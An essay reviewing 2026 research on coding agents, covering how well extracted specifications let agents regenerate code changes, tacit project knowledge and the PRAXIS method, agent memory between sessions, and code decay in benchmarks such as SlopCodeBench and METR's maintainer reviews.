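Paltenghi and Chandra call their check the regeneration test. A fresh agent starts from the repository as it was before the change. It gets the specification and a general instruction to implement it, but not the conversation or the original code. Three graders, all of them language-model agents, then assess what it built:

- *Tests.* The grader runs test commands that a model extracted from the original session. It may adapt a test to a renamed function, but it may not alter what the test expects.
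- *Conditions.* A model has already written yes-or-no questions about the program's behaviour, using the conversation, the original change and the developer's summary of it, but not the specification. The grader counts how many of these conditions the rebuilt code meets.
- *Alignment.* The grader compares the rebuilt code with the original and decides whether it does what the conversation called for. It accepts a different structure.

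The score is 3*t* + 2*c* + *a*, where *t* is the share of tests passed, *c* is the share of conditions met, and *a* is 1 for alignment and 0 otherwise. The maximum score is 6.

The main example in the study is a tool that deletes leftover records when a company shuts down a tenant (one customer's area of a shared system). The old version sent a delete command for every type of record in every group, whether or not the record existed, which wasted a limited supply of writes. A developer working with an agent changed the tool to check which records existed and delete only those. The change was more than 100,000 characters long, and the extracted specification was fewer than 10,000.

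The developer had also written a summary for the people reviewing the change. It was a reasonable summary that explained the new approach and the reason for it. Paltenghi and Chandra gave it to another agent as if it were a specification, and compared the two rebuilds:

| Rebuilt from | Tests passed | Conditions met | Aligned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted specification | 2 of 2 | 12 of 12 | Yes | 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 = 6 |
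| Developer's summary | 0 of 2 | 3 of 12 | No | 3 × 0 + 2 × 0.25 + 0 = 0.5 |

The summary left out the requirement that the tool count failures to read a record separately from failures to delete one, and the agent that worked from it treated the two as the same. Decades earlier, Parnas and Clements had complained that most requirements documents leave the programmer to decide what happens when something goes wrong. The summary also left out the rule that the tool skips a tenant only if both of its lists of groups are empty, and the rebuilt tool stopped when either list was empty.

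The tests failed because the summary did not name a build dependency that had to change. As a result, the rebuilt code never compiled, neither test could run, and the score was three points lower.

### Scores for 68 changes

Paltenghi and Chandra started with 122 sessions from one week at a company. They lost 41 to infrastructure failures and dropped nine because even the original code failed the extracted checks. They got complete scores for 68 of the remaining 72. The percentages below are the shares of tasks that passed each grader. The score also gives partial credit.

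| Rebuilt from | Mean score | Tests | Conditions | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's summary | 4.23 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| Extracted specification | 5.06 | 72.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |

With an extracted specification, 54.4% of the tasks passed all three graders. The other 45.6% failed at least one, so the result is less impressive than 5.06 out of 6 suggests.

The score is high partly because the tests are weak. When Paltenghi and Chandra ran the same checks on the code from before each change, 58% of the tasks passed the tests, since many of the commands only build the project or run old tests. An agent that did nothing would therefore average at least 1.7 points. The conditions are a much better measure, because no task passed them on the old code and only one of 70 passed them on code from an unrelated change. On this measure, the extracted specifications scored 23 percentage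 points higher than the summaries.

That gap may be somewhat inflated. The same model wrote the specifications and the conditions from nearly the same material, so it probably noticed many of the same things both times, and the specifications lost no points for anything it missed both times. The summaries' percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 68, so Paltenghi and Chandra may have scored the summaries on a smaller set. And 5.06 is the best of three runs with the extracted specifications; the other two averaged 4.87 and 4.99. Still, it would be surprising if the summaries had done as well, since developers write them for reviewers who have the code in front of them.

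### Refining the specification

For the 31 tasks that had scored below 6, Paltenghi and Chandra then had a model rewrite the specification and a fresh agent try again, for up to three rounds. Scores improved on 26 of the 31, and the mean for all 68 tasks rose to 5.74.

This figure is favourable because it uses the best attempt at each task, so further attempts could only raise the mean or leave it unchanged. If an unchanged specification led to a perfect rebuild half the time by luck, the chance of at least one perfect rebuild in four attempts would be 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. To separate luck from better writing, Paltenghi and Chandra would have needed to give the unrefined specifications the same number of attempts and keep the best of those too.

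The refining model also had a lot of help, since it was given the original code, the failed rebuild, a condition the rebuild had failed and the grader's explanation. The conditions stayed the same from round to round, so each revision could target a condition that the next agent's work would have to satisfy. A team could reasonably do the same after a real session, because it would have the original code. But the 5.74 figure is poor evidence of how well anyone could specify a change that hasn't been written yet.

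### Detail and copied code

A specification could get a perfect score by including the whole program. A useful specification should also leave the next programmer free to build the program differently. Parnas and Clements set much the same two standards for a requirements document: every statement in it should be true of all acceptable products, and any product that satisfies every statement should be acceptable.

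Paltenghi and Chandra compared three levels of detail. They also measured how many of the original change's distinctive names and values appeared word for word in the specification:

| Specification | Average length in characters | Names and values copied | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2,117 | 23.7% | 4.81 |
| Standard | 6,960 | 38.6% | 5.06 |
| Detailed | 11,836 | 62.6% | 5.55 |

The short specifications scored 4.81, compared with 4.23 for the developers' summaries, even though they were about as long as the summaries, which averaged 2,129 characters. So the extracted specifications seem to have had better content, rather than scoring higher only because they were longer.

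The detailed specifications did best, but Paltenghi and Chandra attribute much of the advantage to copying. The share of tasks that passed the alignment grader, which compares the rebuild with the original, rose from 66% to 89%, a larger rise than for the other graders. Alignment is worth only one point, so that rise accounts for about 0.23 of the 0.49 points gained, and the rest came from the tests and conditions. Copied names may have helped with those too, but some of the extra detail probably described behaviour that the standard specifications had left out.

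### Rebuilds that fail alike

Paltenghi and Chandra had agents rebuild each change three times from the same standard specification, and measured how much text the versions shared on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrelated changes averaged 0.180, while pairs of successful rebuilds averaged 0.888. Pairs of failed rebuilds averaged 0.856, so the agents that failed had mostly written the same wrong code.

Paltenghi and Chandra conclude that a gap in a specification leads separate agents towards the same mistake. The agents all ran on one model, which presumably filled each gap with a typical choice. If the clinic's specification didn't cover appointments booked at short notice, three agents might all send the reminder immediately, and a developer who saw them agree might think the specification was clear.

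This makes the regeneration test less useful for finding ambiguity. Paltenghi and Chandra compare the test to N-version programming, in which separate teams build the same program, and suggest that independent versions expose unstated assumptions. That works only if the versions differ. When they share a wrong assumption, somebody has to ask the people who wanted the program or compare the versions with the original, which doesn't exist for a new program.

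### What an agent can discover for itself

The instructions for writing specifications rest on what Paltenghi and Chandra call the environmental grounding hypothesis, which is that an agent can work out a project's build settings, naming conventions and structure by exploring the repository. If this holds, a specification needs to be concrete only about facts the agent can't discover this way, and can describe everything else in general terms. The clinic's limit of 500 texts a day would be one such fact. Another, in the cleanup tool, was that the limit on writes did not cover a particular service, so the tool had to restrict the requests it sent to that service.

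The results fit this hypothesis. The specifications were on average more than five times shorter than the changes, and over half of them led to a rebuild that passed every grader. But the evidence is indirect. A better test would compare how far scores fell when only the undiscoverable facts were removed from each specification with how far they fell when an equal amount of other text was removed.

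It is also unclear what counts as undiscoverable. The cleanup tool's list also included result codes, in which 2 meant a failed deletion and 3 meant a failed read. If other programs relied on those numbers, the new code had to use the same ones. But if the original agent made them up during the session, they were undiscoverable only because the researchers had removed the code that contained them, and any other numbers might have worked as well.

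The rebuilding agents may also have had access to tests written for the change they were trying to reproduce. The instructions for writing a specification include the statement that test changes are "already present in the working directory", which may have been true when the agents started work. The agents that worked from summaries presumably had the same access, so this wouldn't make the comparison unfair, but it would raise the scores of both groups.

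An agent with no repository to explore has a much harder task. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries from scratch. For each library, a model had written a statement of intent, a list of requirements and a description of the architecture, using files such as the README and a map of the library's internal dependencies. The agent also received the names the tests would use and 30% of the tests. With the statement of intent as its only document, it passed 33.7% of the hidden tests. With all three documents it passed 35.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

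These low scores don't show how much the surrounding code helped in Paltenghi and Chandra's experiment, because writing a whole library is more work than making one change, the agent had no conversation to draw on, and 69% of the runs used up their allowance of steps. Sas and colleagues also measured how closely the agent's division of the code into modules matched the original, excluding modules whose names they had revealed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match rose from 0.54 to 0.63 when the agent had the extra documents. Documents can therefore convey some of a program's design that its tests don't check, even if in this case they did little to improve its behaviour.

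### Requirements, accidents and reasons

The programmer Chad Fowler welcomes the idea of writing the specification last. His first specifications of a system are always wrong, and he finds out what he wants by building something. In *The Spec Can Come Later*, Fowler (2026) says that developers discover what they mean through the first implementation and use the second to check whether they wrote it down. He adds that a faithfully regenerated bug is still a bug, so somebody has to decide which discoveries are requirements and which were accidents.

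The regeneration test measures how well the specification preserves the change, not whether the change was what people wanted. If the clinic's specification requires short-notice reminders to be sent at once, a rebuild that does so can score 6 out of 6, even if the clinic would rather skip them. The only evidence here about what people wanted is that the developers accepted the original code.

Knowing the reasons behind a change would help to separate requirements from accidents, but reasons are harder to recover than behaviour. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, looked for reasons in the records of 63 changes to five Java projects. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. Issue reports and pull requests more often included the need for it and the alternatives, but no one kind of document consistently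 had everything. In one project, the developers wrote in a commit message that they were dropping support for ALPN, a network feature. The reason, a bug in Android 4.4 that could crash the program, appeared only in a code comment and two issue reports.

A conversation with an agent probably contains more reasons than a commit message does. But developers often settle the important questions with each other before they open the agent. Kim (2026), in *The Conversations Beneath the Code*, points out that a record of the session leaves out the meeting that led to the prompt. If the clinic's managers chose 48 hours in a meeting, no model could extract their reason from the session.

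Some reasons appear in the session but may be left out of the specification. Parnas and Clements wanted developers to record the alternatives they had rejected, but Paltenghi and Chandra's instructions don't require this. The clinic's agent considered deleting the old reminder before it found the monthly report, and a model could easily omit that from a specification. The tool *Tracybot* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the conversation and linking it to the code, so that a developer can click on a line and read the exchange that produced it. However, the developer may have to read a long exchange to find one relevant sentence.

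### A known change and a new demand

These results don't refute Naur's claim that nobody can revive a program from its documentation alone, because the rebuilding agents could read the rest of the program and only had to reproduce a change. In one respect, their task was closer to the fresh start that Naur recommended for a dead program, since they didn't see the original version of the change.

The experiment does not test the ability that mattered most to Naur, which was meeting a new demand. A specification that a model writes in hindsight can cover the questions the change raised, such as what to do when a read fails, but nobody can list the questions that future requests will raise. Parnas and Clements suggested a partial remedy, a section in the requirements document on which parts of the system were likely to change, but Paltenghi and Chandra's specifications have no such section.

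The graders also don't measure most of what Naur meant by a change that fits, because they check behaviour, and the alignment grader is designed to accept any structure. An agent could rebuild the clinic's sick-day texts as a separate script and still get full marks.

This would matter more if specifications replaced code as the lasting record of a program, because every new request would then start from the specification. Paltenghi and Chandra hope for this change, and Monperrus (2026) also proposes it in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*.

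Researchers could test this with changes that developers have already made. They would choose a component with a long history and give agents its code from an earlier date. Some agents would also get specifications extracted from earlier sessions, some would get the developers' summaries, and some would get only the code. All the agents would then attempt the next change the developers made. People who know the component would judge how well each attempt fits, without knowing what the agent had read.

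The clinic might next ask for reminders to go to patients' carers as well. Moving one appointment would then cancel two reminders, and the monthly report would count both. An agent whose specification explained why cancelled reminders stay on record would have a good chance of noticing this and asking the clinic which number it wants. An agent with only the code would have to find the report on its own.

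## What happens when the knowledge an agent needs was never written?

An agent can have access to all the relevant code and still write the wrong thing. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *PRAXIS* on KoCo-Bench, a benchmark drawn from 25 projects in specialized areas such as training language models. In each task, an agent writes code for one of these projects from a description. The agent OpenHands, running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19.1% of the tasks.

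Jiang and colleagues then gave the agent the source code of everything that a correct solution depended on. This raised its success rate from 19.1% to about 22.9%, a relative gain of 19.9%. They also had the agent explore the project and summarize what it learned about those dependencies, and supplied the summaries along with the code. They report a further gain of only 4.8%, but don't give the baseline. If they were comparing with the source code alone, which seems likely, the success rate reached about 24.0%. If they were comparing with the original 19.1%, it reached only 20.0%, which would mean that adding the summaries made the results worse. Either way, at least three quarters of the tasks still failed.

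They concluded that the agent lacked tacit knowledge, meaning the business rules, conventions and agreements between modules that developers learn by working on a project and don't write down.

### Two agreements between modules

The main example is a function that sets up an engine that answers questions from a collection of documents. The engine cuts the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts a user's question the same way, finds the chunks with the closest numbers and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer.

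The agent's function ran without error but failed every test. The project puts each question into a fixed template before converting it to numbers, so the chunks need the same template for the numbers to be comparable. The agent converted the chunks without the template. It also failed to add the language model to a shared list called a router. The engine didn't need the router because it received the model directly, but two other parts of the program look the model up there and use a default model, without warning, if they don't find it.

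The clinic's program might contain a similar agreement. Suppose it stores phone numbers in international form so that it can identify a patient who texts back "CANCEL". An agent writes a tool for importing patients from another clinic and keeps their numbers as the receptionists typed them. Reminders go out as usual, but the program can't match these patients' replies to their appointments. The import tool looks fine by itself, and nobody wrote a comment saying that its number format must match the one used by the code for replies.

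Jiang and colleagues write that such knowledge exists only in developers' minds. That seems too strong for their own example, because the code that handles questions applies the template, and the other parts of the program use the router. An agent that read those files closely could probably have worked out both agreements, but this one had no reason to look. Facts such as the clinic's phone contract are different, because no agent could have discovered them.

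### Why the agent noticed nothing

The work record contains no search for either agreement and no sign of doubt. The agent's code used each interface as documented, and nothing crashed. When an agent fixes a bug, it has a symptom to start from. Here the first symptom would have been slightly worse answers, which somebody would have noticed only after using the finished engine for a while.

Agents also sometimes carry on when they have clear evidence that they need help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to repair tasks that agents could not overcome without outside help, such as a blocked environment. They collected 19,371 runs from eight leading models. Nearly every run that needed help produced enough evidence to show it, usually within a few steps, but a third of these runs continued until they had used up their budget. Better judgement about existing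 evidence might fix that, but it wouldn't have helped with the template, where the agent had no evidence that it needed help.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, comes closer to the template case. Its tasks contain missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that an agent discovers only as it works, and the agent may ask for help. No leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information. In one common failure, the model was confident in a wrong belief and never detected a gap. Training a smaller model improved both its questions and its results, and the improvement carried over to another kind of task. This is encouraging, although the benchmark's gaps are ones an agent can discover by exploring.

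The person making the request may not notice the gap either. *RealSWE* (2026) advises developers to state the behaviour they want when they report a bug and their motivation when they ask for a feature. It adds that developers may leave out this information because they don't realize it is useful. In that case, the developer could supply what's missing in a sentence, but neither they nor the agent knows to bring it up.

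### Practising on existing functions

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, which they also call PRAXIS, lets an agent make mistakes on code the project already has:

1. PRAXIS maps which functions call each other or use each other's data. It selects functions that contain business rules, that many others call, or that call many others.
2. A language model writes a description of each function and a set of test inputs. PRAXIS keeps the function only if the inputs run more than 80% of its lines.
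3. PRAXIS removes the body of the function, and the agent writes its own version.
4. PRAXIS runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent has up to three rounds to correct its version. If differences remain, it sees the original.
5. The agent writes notes on what the differences taught it. Each note contains a rule, the situation in which it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score from 0 to 1.
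6. PRAXIS attaches each note to the function it came from, and to connected functions if a model judges it relevant to them.
7. When an agent later starts a real task, or searches, reads or edits one of these functions, PRAXIS shows it the notes that score at least 0.7.

At the clinic, an agent might practise on the function that registers a new patient. Its version stores the number 07700 900123 as entered, while the original stores it as +447700900123. If the agent looks for the reason, it will find the code for replies and can write a note about the number format and that code. The agent that builds the import tool will then see the note when it opens the registration code, even if it doesn't suspect that anything is missing.

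The confidence scores are less reliable than they look. When several notes state the same rule, PRAXIS merges them and computes a combined confidence of 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)…, where each *c* is one note's score. A note that scores 0.5 is too weak to show on its own, but two of them merged score 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is high enough. The formula assumes that the notes are independent, but the same model wrote both and could have made the same mistake twice, much as Paltenghi and Chandra's agents filled gaps in a specification with the same wrong code.

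### What practice added

Jiang and colleagues compared PRAXIS with four ordinary agents and with two methods that also learn from past attempts, SWE-Exp and Trace2Skill. All of them used DeepSeek-V3.2, and the functions used for practice did not include any that the benchmark tested:

| Method | Tasks solved | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Exp | 7.8% | 20.8% |
| Model without an agent | 10.7% | 29.7% |
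| OpenHands | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode | 24.4% | 52.4% |
| Trace2Skill | 25.2% | 51.4% |
| SWE-Agent | 26.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenCollab | 27.5% | 50.3% |
| OpenHands with PRAXIS | 32.1% | 56.0% |

Judging by the percentages, there were 131 tasks, of which OpenHands solved 25 alone and 42 with PRAXIS. The headline 16.7% improvement over the best competitor is relative and amounts to six more solved tasks. Jiang and colleagues report a significance test only for the share of tests passed. The gain from adding PRAXIS also varied by type of project. OpenHands went from 10 to 19 solved tasks out of 52 in projects for building agents, but only from 10 to 12 out of 53 in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results).

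Results with other models varied even more. PRAXIS raised GPT-5.5 from 16.0% to 42.7%, but Qwen3.6-Plus only from 26.0% to 27.5%, a gain of two tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that strong general models with little knowledge of a domain gain the most, which is plausible, but they tried only three models. PRAXIS also raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 26.0% to 35.1% when the agent was SWE-Agent instead of OpenHands. On a second benchmark, of bugs in six scientific programs, it raised OpenHands from 27.2% to 31.2%, with the largest gain on the hardest bugs.

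Practising on one function was enough to beat Trace2Skill, and success kept rising as the number of practised functions increased to ten, the most that Jiang and colleagues tried. The practice uses extra tokens, but a project needs to do it only once.

They also removed one part of PRAXIS at a time. Without practice, the agent wrote its notes after only reading the source code, and success fell from 32.1% to 27.5%. This was the largest drop, and they take it as confirmation that reading code can't recover tacit knowledge. The results seem to support a weaker conclusion, because the version without practice still solved 36 tasks, 11 more than OpenHands alone. About two thirds of the gain therefore didn't depend on practice. Removing any one of the other parts, such as showing notes automatically, left success between 28.2% and 29.0%. An agent can apparently learn a good deal from reading code,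 provided that it gets the resulting notes in a usable form when it works on the relevant code.

### Unwritten, but not hard to write

Jiang and colleagues call this knowledge tacit, but a language model wrote it down in short notes. Two volunteer engineers examined 75 of the notes and classed 34.7% as business rules, 24.0% as ways of using particular interfaces, 22.7% as undocumented agreements about inputs and outputs, and 14.7% as conventions for handling errors. The rest concerned style. On average, the engineers rated the notes 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness and 3.62 for how easily they could trace the evidence. Jiang and colleagues also checked 50 tasks by hand. The agent used the notes in 41, and the notes made a real contribution in 36.

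Much of the missing knowledge could have been written down, but nobody had done it. Collins would call this knowledge relational, and it supports only the weakest of the three claims about why a programmer's knowledge stays out of documents. Jiang and colleagues say it would be impractical to ask developers to record every such rule, and they are probably right. A large program contains a huge number of small agreements, and the people who know them can't easily guess which ones a newcomer will break. Mistakes made in practice help them narrow this down, as group B's proposals did for Naur's group A.

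The results don't show that all of a program's theory could go into notes. Even with PRAXIS, the agent failed 89 of the 131 tasks, and Jiang and colleagues don't say how many of those failures came from missing knowledge rather than a lack of skill. Some of the failed tasks may have required a sense of what fits the program that no note would supply.

### What existing code cannot teach

Naur wanted newcomers to work beside people who already had the theory. In PRAXIS, the agent learns from the original function instead. Comparing outputs shows the agent that its version differs, but not whether anyone cares about the difference. If the original contains a bug, the agent may well record the bug as a rule.

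Practice also can't reveal an intention that makes no difference to what the code does. An agent that practises on the clinic's scheduling function will learn that reminders go out 48 hours ahead, but it won't learn about the waiting list from any test input.

Decisions to leave something out are especially hard to recover. In *Everything the model forgets between sessions* (Leth, 2026), a developer describes banning a word from the interface of a food journal because it promised more certainty than the app could deliver. Leth replaced the word everywhere but forgot to record the ban, and a few weeks later Claude Code used the word again in reasonable new text. An agent could have practised on every function in the app without learning about the ban, because the app would look the same if the developer had never thought of the word.

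Writing down a team's decision in one sentence can be enough for agents to follow it. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested agents on a team decision that appeared nowhere in the code. Both a strong and a weak Claude model went against the decision every time when they had no record of it, and neither did when they had a record from an earlier session. The test had only five runs per condition, and Muku built the memory system it used. But the result is hardly surprising, because a stronger model has no better way than a weaker one to guess what a team decided.

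### Passed on by word of mouth

Human developers usually get unwritten knowledge by asking each other. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organizations, then surveyed 80 practitioners. Interviewees reported that the reasons for a design, its historical constraints and the project's conventions often existed only in developers' heads. One said that some knowledge is "passed down by word of mouth", and that better search is useless when the answer isn't in the code. The interviewee could ask a developer why the code was that way, but "the model has no way to ask".

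Many agents can ask the developer who started the session. But that developer may not know the answer, and the agent often has no way to reach the person who does.

Lyu and colleagues list three remedies, with the share of survey respondents who rated each one effective:

- Turn recurring knowledge into skills, which are instructions an agent loads when they are relevant (83.8%).
- Give the agent context a little at a time, as the task requires it (73.1%).
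- Have the agent pause and ask a person when it lacks something (83.5%).

These ratings are opinions, and the study didn't measure whether the remedies worked. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and all the respondents build agents, which may make them optimistic that agents can be fixed. An agent can pause to ask only if it notices that it lacks something, and OpenHands would not have paused over the template. Skills don't depend on the agent noticing, but a team usually learns that a pitfall is recurring only after people or agents have run into it more than once.

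### What agents keep between sessions

Whether an agent can carry what it learned from practice or from a colleague's answer into later sessions depends largely on its harness. *Inside the Scaffold* found no memory between sessions in five open-source agents, including OpenHands and SWE-Agent, the two that Jiang and colleagues used. Five others, built for developers to work with interactively, had some. For example, OpenCode stores whole sessions so that a developer can resume them, and Cline lets the model write lasting rules for itself.

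The big commercial agents now save notes as well. Claude Code does so by default, and developers can read and edit the notes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Codex can extract preferences, conventions and known pitfalls from finished sessions, but this feature was off by default in May 2026. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other documents in the repository.

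GitHub's Copilot shares its notes among everyone who works on a repository, so an agent fixing one developer's bug can use what another agent learned while reviewing a colleague's code. In GitHub's (2026) test with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't, a difference too large to be chance. This is the best evidence so far that saved memory helps in ordinary work. Merge decisions can also reflect preferences that no test covers. But GitHub was evaluating its own product, and it doesn't say how many pull requests it compared or why developers accepted more of them.

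Experiments that measure success more directly give mixed results. *Stratum* (Sehgal and Panahandeh, 2026) gave a new agent the notes that a different model had saved in an earlier session. The new agent identified the file responsible for a bug in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 for an agent that could only search. Finding the file is an important step, but the agent still has to fix the bug.

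*VibeMemBench* (2026) measured whether agents passed the tests, using 111 tasks from 90 repositories. It included a task only if notes from earlier work on the same repository had helped a reference model with it. Other models then received the same notes:

| Model | Solved without notes | Solved with notes |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| glm-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% |
| glm-5.2 | 76.8% | 80.4% |
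| kimi-k2.7-code | 69.8% | 74.3% |
| qwen3.8-max | 79.1% | 80.2% |

None of these gains is clearly distinguishable from chance, even though the choice of tasks favoured the notes. All five models did need fewer steps. When four existing memory systems had to select useful information from the repository's history themselves, agents did worse than with no memory in 11 of 12 combinations of model and system. *VibeMemBench* attributes much of this worse performance to the form of the records, which contained too much raw transcript.

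These systems seem better suited to facts about code than to intent. Copilot stores each fact with references to particular lines of code, and the agent checks those lines before relying on the fact. In GitHub's tests, this check caught false memories that the testers had planted. But no line of code supports the clinic's reason for choosing 48 hours, so the check can't confirm it. Copilot also deletes any fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*. This removes stale entries, but a lesson about the clinic's yearly flu invitations would probably be gone by the following autumn.

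## Do programs decay when they are changed without their theory?

Naur's view leads to two predictions. If people change a program without having its theory, its structure should decay, as he said the compiler's did over ten years. If everyone who has the theory leaves, a new team should fail to rebuild the theory from the texts, or succeed only with great difficulty. He supported the first prediction with one story and gave no example of the second. Researchers have since followed hundreds of open-source projects whose main developers left. Coding agents also make it easy to watch a program change hands many times, because each new session starts without the understanding built up in the last one.

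### Projects that lost their main developers

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. They estimated each project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble. They did this by identifying the main developers behind at least half of the files, based on who created each file and who changed it most. The truck factor was one in 57% of the projects. They counted a developer as gone if that person's last commit was at least a year before the project's latest.

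By this measure, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their main developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that somebody new became a main developer. Just one person took on that role in 86% of the surviving projects, and in 64% the change happened within a year.

Not all of these programs were dead in Naur's sense. In 52% of the survivors, every new main developer had already contributed before the old ones left, and could have picked up some of the theory from them. Newcomers alone rescued 41% of the survivors, or about 52 projects. These are the most likely cases of revival, though some of the newcomers probably had help. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 of the people who took over, and 12 of the 29 who said what had helped them mentioned friendly and active owners or members. One wrote that "the responsiveness of the existing maintainer was the key factor". A developer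 who has stopped writing code may still answer questions or come back. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, cites a study of 18 projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning.

Few of the difficulties the new developers reported were ones Naur would have expected. Of the 27 who answered the question about difficulties, seven lacked time, five had trouble getting access to the main repository, and four had to keep the program compatible with older versions. Only three mentioned a lack of experience, and missing documentation isn't among the barriers. But the survey reached only people who had succeeded, so it missed anyone who tried to understand an abandoned program and gave up. More than half of the respondents had also used the program before, so they already knew a good deal about what it was for.

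The 187 projects that did not survive are also poor evidence for Naur, since perhaps nobody wanted to take them over. The survivors were younger when they lost their developers (a median of three years, against four) and had fewer commits (384 against 694). This may be because larger programs are harder to take over, but Avelino and colleagues suggest that the older projects were either complete or failed to attract anyone. Developers themselves disagree about the danger. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), the developers of only 24 projects, 39% of those that responded, agreed that losing their main authors would mean trouble.

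These studies show that strangers sometimes keep a program going, but they don't show what happens to its design. A project would count as surviving even if its new main developer threw away half of the old files and wrote new ones, although that is closer to the fresh start Naur recommended.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured the code itself. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight rounds, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. In the first round, an agent writes a program from a description of its outward behaviour. In each later round, the agent gets a new request and has to extend its own code.

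In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The tool first handles only Python files. Later rounds add JavaScript and C++, then searching by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the tool will have to undo them in the second round and again in the fifth. The agent never sees the tests and doesn't know the next request in advance.

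Each round is also a new session. The agent gets its earlier code but not the conversation that produced it, so it loses whatever theory it had built.

All 15 models failed at least one test on every problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. This standard is harsh because tests from earlier checkpoints still count, so one uncorrected mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. Counting only each checkpoint's new tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints, and it passed the core tests, which cover explicitly stated behaviour, at 66.8%. Across models, the pass rate on the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem. Orlanski and colleagues cite another benchmark, by Deng and colleagues, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. The newest models in *SlopCodeBench*, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are now several releases old.

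Later requests may simply be harder, so falling scores don't prove that the code had decayed. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also measured what they call structural erosion, the tendency of complexity to pile up in a few functions. They first give every function *f* a complexity mass:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

SLOC is the number of lines of code. CC, or cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function, so each "if" normally adds one. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose the clinic's program has one function with 100 lines and a CC of 12, and four with 25 lines and a CC of 3. The large function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120, and the small ones have 3 × √25 = 15 each. Erosion is then 120 / (120 + 60), or about 0.67.

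Agents' code averaged 0.68, and erosion rose in 77% of the runs. For one problem, for example, Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function and had expanded it to 240 lines by the eighth round, with seven nearly identical pairs of branches for reading the user's options. Verbosity, the share of lines that were duplicated or matched one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, rose in 75.5% of the runs.

For comparison, erosion averaged 0.34 in 473 human-maintained Python projects and rose over time in 53% of them. Decay is therefore common even when people stay with a program, but less common than in the agents' runs. The agents' erosion also grew about five times as fast per step, but that figure is hard to interpret because each agent step added a whole new feature, while each step in the human projects was the gap between two randomly sampled commits.

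Instructions made a large difference to how tidy the code was. In one condition, the prompt listed bad habits to avoid. In another, the agent had to write a plan first. The results for GPT 5.5 were:

| | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| List of bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Human projects | n/a | 0.34 | 0.19 |

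With either instruction, GPT 5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project, although the human projects were mostly much larger and older. The instructions generally improved the first version but did little to slow the decay afterwards. If erosion were what made the programs hard to extend, one would expect the instructions to help the agent pass later rounds, but they didn't. Part of the drop in the first column may be luck, since the ordinary prompt's figures come from each model's best run.

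Erosion is also only loosely related to what Naur meant by decay. If an agent put the clinic's sick-day texts in a separate script of small, neat functions, erosion would go down, even though the script duplicated the daily limit. The benchmark also has no comparison group of agents that kept their understanding from round to round, and such a group might have written equally bloated code. *SlopCodeBench* is good evidence that these models' programs got messier as they grew, but it doesn't establish that forgetting was the cause.

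### Patches that pass and maintainers reject

Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, so they probably have its theory. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three well-known Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written them.

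The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, an acceptance rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Their reasons varied. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests would have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. This second group is closest to Naur's unintegrated patches, but some of its faults were matters of style that an agent could learn from a page of instructions. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR stresses that the result doesn't show a fixed limit on their abilities.

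The models were also old, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. The step from Claude 4 Opus to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, so current models may well do better. Contamination probably helped the agents, since models may have seen the benchmark's tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated.

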